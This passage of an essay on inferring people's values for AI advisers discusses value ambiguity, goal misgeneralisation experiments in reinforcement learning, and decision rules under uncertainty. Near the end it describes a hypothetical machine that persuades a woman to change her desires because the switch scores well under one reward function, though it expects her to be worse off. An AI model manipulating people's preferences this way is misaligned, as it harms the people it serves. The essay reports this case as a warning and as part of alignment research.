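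This is a good reply to the claim that all 2ⁿ patterns are equally credible. Anna probably doesn't want a pension fund for its own sake, so if we know that money is useful to her, we can recommend the fund with lower fees, unless she cares about something that only the expensive one offers.

It is harder to work out whether she should save at all. Suppose that saving would lower her chance of being poor at eighty from 40% to 10%, and that going without the money now would cost her 2 units of value. If being poor at eighty would be v units worse for her than not being poor, saving is worth

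0.3v − 2,

so she should save if v is more than about 6.7. Some of v comes from things she already shows that she dislikes, such as being cold. But it also depends on how much she cares now about what happens to her in forty years, and buying lunch doesn't reveal that. Reasoning from one value to another eventually reaches things a person values for their own sake. If k of these basic values remain open, with two possibilities each, there are 2ᵏ patterns. This may be far fewer than 2ⁿ, but it is still more than one.

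De Font-Reaulx's formula also uses the person's own beliefs, which may be false. Someone may value smoking only because she thinks it is harmless. The paper leaves open whether a machine should help her smoke. Under the proposal, the observer would keep her basic values but replace her beliefs with accurate ones, which is a further normative assumption.

Experiments on language models give some evidence of how hard it is to predict one value from another. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how this changed their behaviour on a wider set of 66. The similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity in the models' internal activity when they applied the values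 was a better predictor (0.45). These results suggest caution about assuming that two values go together because their descriptions sound alike. They don't test de Font-Reaulx's claim about how people's reasons fit together, because they concern the side effects of training.

### Moral views that agree in daily life

Someone's everyday choices can leave open which basic values they hold. Suppose Anna thinks an act is right if it makes people as happy as possible, while her brother thinks it is right if it respects what people have agreed to. Both return lost wallets, keep their promises and sit with sick friends. In ordinary life, the usual way to make people happier is to give them something they have agreed to, so the two views nearly always lead to the same choice.

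If someone could make everyone content for life by secretly putting a harmless drug in the water supply, Anna's view would seem to require doing so, and her brother's would forbid it. An observer who had watched both of them for forty years might have had no evidence of this disagreement, and Anna and her brother might not have known about it themselves.

Some of the disagreement between moral views about extreme plans is purely statistical. Suppose the scores of ordinary plans under two moral views follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. The best of 1,000 plans under the first view will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average on that view and about 2.9 on the second. It often won't be the best plan under the second view, but it will still be excellent by that standard. With a million plans, the figures are 4.9 and 4.4. If this were the only problem, an adviser who had learned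 the wrong view would still do a great deal of good.

The drug poses a different kind of problem because it lies outside the range of ordinary plans, not at its extreme. The correlation of 0.9 came from situations where happiness and consent go together, so it isn't evidence about a case where one occurs without the other. A machine that searches very widely for the highest-scoring plan is also more likely than a person to find such cases.

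### When artificial agents learn the wrong goal

Computer scientists can study this directly, because they know which goal they meant an artificial agent to learn. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which it had to avoid enemies and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so running to the right earned the same reward as fetching the coin. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

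More of the same training does not remove the ambiguity. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. When the coin was placed randomly, the agent got it in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. Even that small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. More generally, according to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), training is ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation, and it may then produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in other situations.

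A little variety can prevent this. In another version of the experiment, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent learned to fetch it from anywhere in the level. Similarly, a few easy choices that separate speed from comfort might show an observer what Anna would want in situations much less like her usual journey.

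Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how much variety agents need in training. In one of their three games, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse tended to head for the corner wherever the cheese was, until about 10% of the training mazes had cheese elsewhere. In a second game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, it was enough for the cheese to be off the dish about 1% of the time in training.

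The researchers then tried methods that repeatedly pick out mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese does worst in mazes that separate the two goals, so it gets more practice on them. In the corner game, all the methods worked when only 1% of the original mazes had cheese elsewhere. The strongest, which could calculate the best possible score exactly, worked in all three games at every proportion above zero that the researchers tried, down to one maze in 100,000.

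An observer could similarly search for situations where the remaining hypotheses about Anna's values disagree. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in those situations, so the mouse learns whether it has found the cheese. Many of the situations where the hypotheses about Anna disagree are hard cases, in which the observer has no such signal and doesn't trust her choices. The search helps only if it finds an easy case where they disagree.

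Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked what agents prefer when their training leaves the question open. They trained 108 agents to find one or two coloured shapes, such as a red cross, in mazes. They then tested which object each agent went to first in 276 pairs made from 24 objects. A single score for each object predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores.

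The training did not require the agents to be this consistent. Their preferences depended partly on which features were easiest to pick up, with shape usually mattering more than colour, and partly on the order in which they had learned their goals. Someone who saw only the tests could easily think a designer had intended these preferences. Consistent behaviour in a new situation is therefore weak evidence that training had settled what the agent should want there. People's consistency can be misleading in the same way, as when the prices students named were orderly but depended on their social security numbers.

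### Values that are not there yet

The argument so far has assumed that one of the 2ⁿ patterns is right, even if no observer could tell which. Sometimes this is realistic. Anna may know that she would hate to live far from her sister but never have had to act on it, and an observer could find out by asking her. But suppose medicine made it possible to live to three hundred. Anna might have no view about whether she wanted to, and the view she formed might depend on whether she first thought about her great-great-grandchildren or her job.

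De Font-Reaulx defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how she would judge it if she encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. This definition gives a single answer only if she would judge the outcome the same way however she encountered it. If every fair and accurate way of informing Anna would lead her to the same judgement, her value is already settled, even though the observer doesn't know it. If equally fair ways would lead her to different lasting judgements, she has not yet formed the value, so more accurate inference could not reveal it.

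In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences may be incomplete. Someone may neither prefer one of two options nor find them equally good. A small improvement to one option can distinguish this from indifference. If Anna were exactly indifferent between becoming a nurse and becoming a lawyer, an extra £100 a year for nurses should decide the matter. If she is still just as torn, she has probably not worked out how to compare the two lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning a reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks and for contexts in which people are willing to weigh their values against one another. Anna's choices of lunch probably meet this condition, but they don't show that she has weighed the values involved in choosing a career.

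People's ability to understand each other may not extend much beyond familiar situations. We can often tell what a friend wants because our minds work in similar ways and we have had years of practice in ordinary situations. Programmers use the same ability when they check whether a machine's account of someone's values looks right. In a situation unlike any that people have experienced, a person's friends, the programmers and the person herself may all be guessing what she would want.

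The concepts people use to express their values can also fail to apply clearly to new cases. Anna likes her food to be natural. In her supermarket, "natural" food is mostly traditional and lightly processed, and she believes it is healthier and causes less pollution. Meat grown from cells in a tank might cause less pollution without being traditional. A machine could try to separate the qualities she associates with "natural", estimate how much she cares about each, and extend those preferences to the new product. Standard machine learning might manage this if the machine already knew which things were healthy, traditional or polluting.

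If Anna wants conscious beings not to suffer, for example, a machine applying that value to an artificial mind would have to know whether the mind was conscious, and her behaviour towards her cat would not be enough to show that. Anna would probably have to think about what she meant, and might change her mind about what mattered. People do this kind of reasoning, but it is unclear how to turn it into a procedure for a machine to follow.

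A more pessimistic view is that human values work like a program trained on a narrow range of examples, giving sensible answers within that range and nearly random ones outside it. If so, a record of someone's reaction to a very strange situation would be mostly noise. Unlike many such programs, people can notice that they are out of their depth and stop to think. Careful reasoning has also served people well in cities and laboratories, which are very unlike the places where humans evolved. But a persuasive bad argument can mislead even a careful thinker, and new technology may present people with unfamiliar choices faster than they can consider them.

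### Acting only where the remaining values agree

An adviser who can't identify Anna's values might still help by recommending an option only if it is better under every reward function that remains credible. Suppose her easy choices show that she values an hour of free time at between £8 and £14. A new job would pay £5,000 a year more. If it took 300 extra hours a year, she would earn nearly £17 for each, so she should accept. If it took 700, she would earn about £7 for each, so she should refuse. If it took 400, she would earn £12.50 for each, and the adviser should say that her easy choices don't settle whether she should accept.

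This advice assumes that losing 300 hours a year is 300 times as bad for Anna as losing one. If each further hour lost is worse than the last, even the first recommendation may be wrong. The rule protects Anna from uncertainty only if her real values are among those the adviser considers. The adviser could add more possibilities to be safe, but each one can only reduce the number of recommendations. If all 2ⁿ patterns remained credible, they would not all agree on any hard case, so the adviser could make no recommendations.

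The rule works best for outcomes that would damage almost everything people care about. De Font-Reaulx points out that people would want to avoid an unprecedented catastrophe for the same reason they want to avoid a scorpion. Anna and her brother would probably agree about avoiding such a catastrophe, even though their moral views conflict over the drug.

Another option is to average over the possible reward functions according to how likely each is. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a danger in this, when a machine can influence what people want. Suppose a machine could help Anna achieve 60% of the best possible result by her ordinary values. Or it could talk her into wanting something that is very easy to provide. The machine gives a 5% probability to a switching reward function, which matches her ordinary values if the machine leaves her alone and her new desires if it persuades her. Persuading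 her would achieve 100% by that function and, say, 59% by her ordinary values. The average is

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 59 ≈ 61%,

so the machine would persuade her, although it is 95% sure that this makes her worse off. An adviser who required agreement would leave her alone, because persuasion is worse by her ordinary values.

Requiring agreement also has a cost, because doing nothing has consequences of its own. If an adviser stays silent about Anna's pension, her company's default decides for her. An adviser could instead choose the option with the smallest possible regret. Suppose Anna is deciding whether to move near her sister, and the adviser can't tell whether she would value that more than the life she has now:

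| Option | Value if she cares more about her sister | Value if she cares more about her present life | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move permanently | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stay | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Rent a flat near her sister for a year | 7 | 7 | 3 |

The two reward functions disagree about whether renting is better than moving and whether it is better than staying. An adviser who required agreement would therefore not recommend renting, but one who wanted to limit regret would. Calculating regret this way requires measuring both reward functions in the same units, and easy choices don't determine how to do that. If every number in the third column were ten times larger, staying would limit regret the most.

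An adviser or machine must notice that a case is unfamiliar before it can use any of these rules. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that no reward function fixed in advance can handle all the uncertainty of new situations, and makes detecting that uncertainty a central research question. Observing new situations can help even when nobody supplies the right answers. A second agent in *CoinRun* kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without any information about rewards there. In one level, it went back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck.

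If Anna already had a settled preference that she had never needed to show, a year near her sister would provide new evidence of it. If she had not yet formed one, the year would help determine what she came to want. She might make friends there and no longer wish to leave. If she spent the year at home, she might become more attached to the life she already had.
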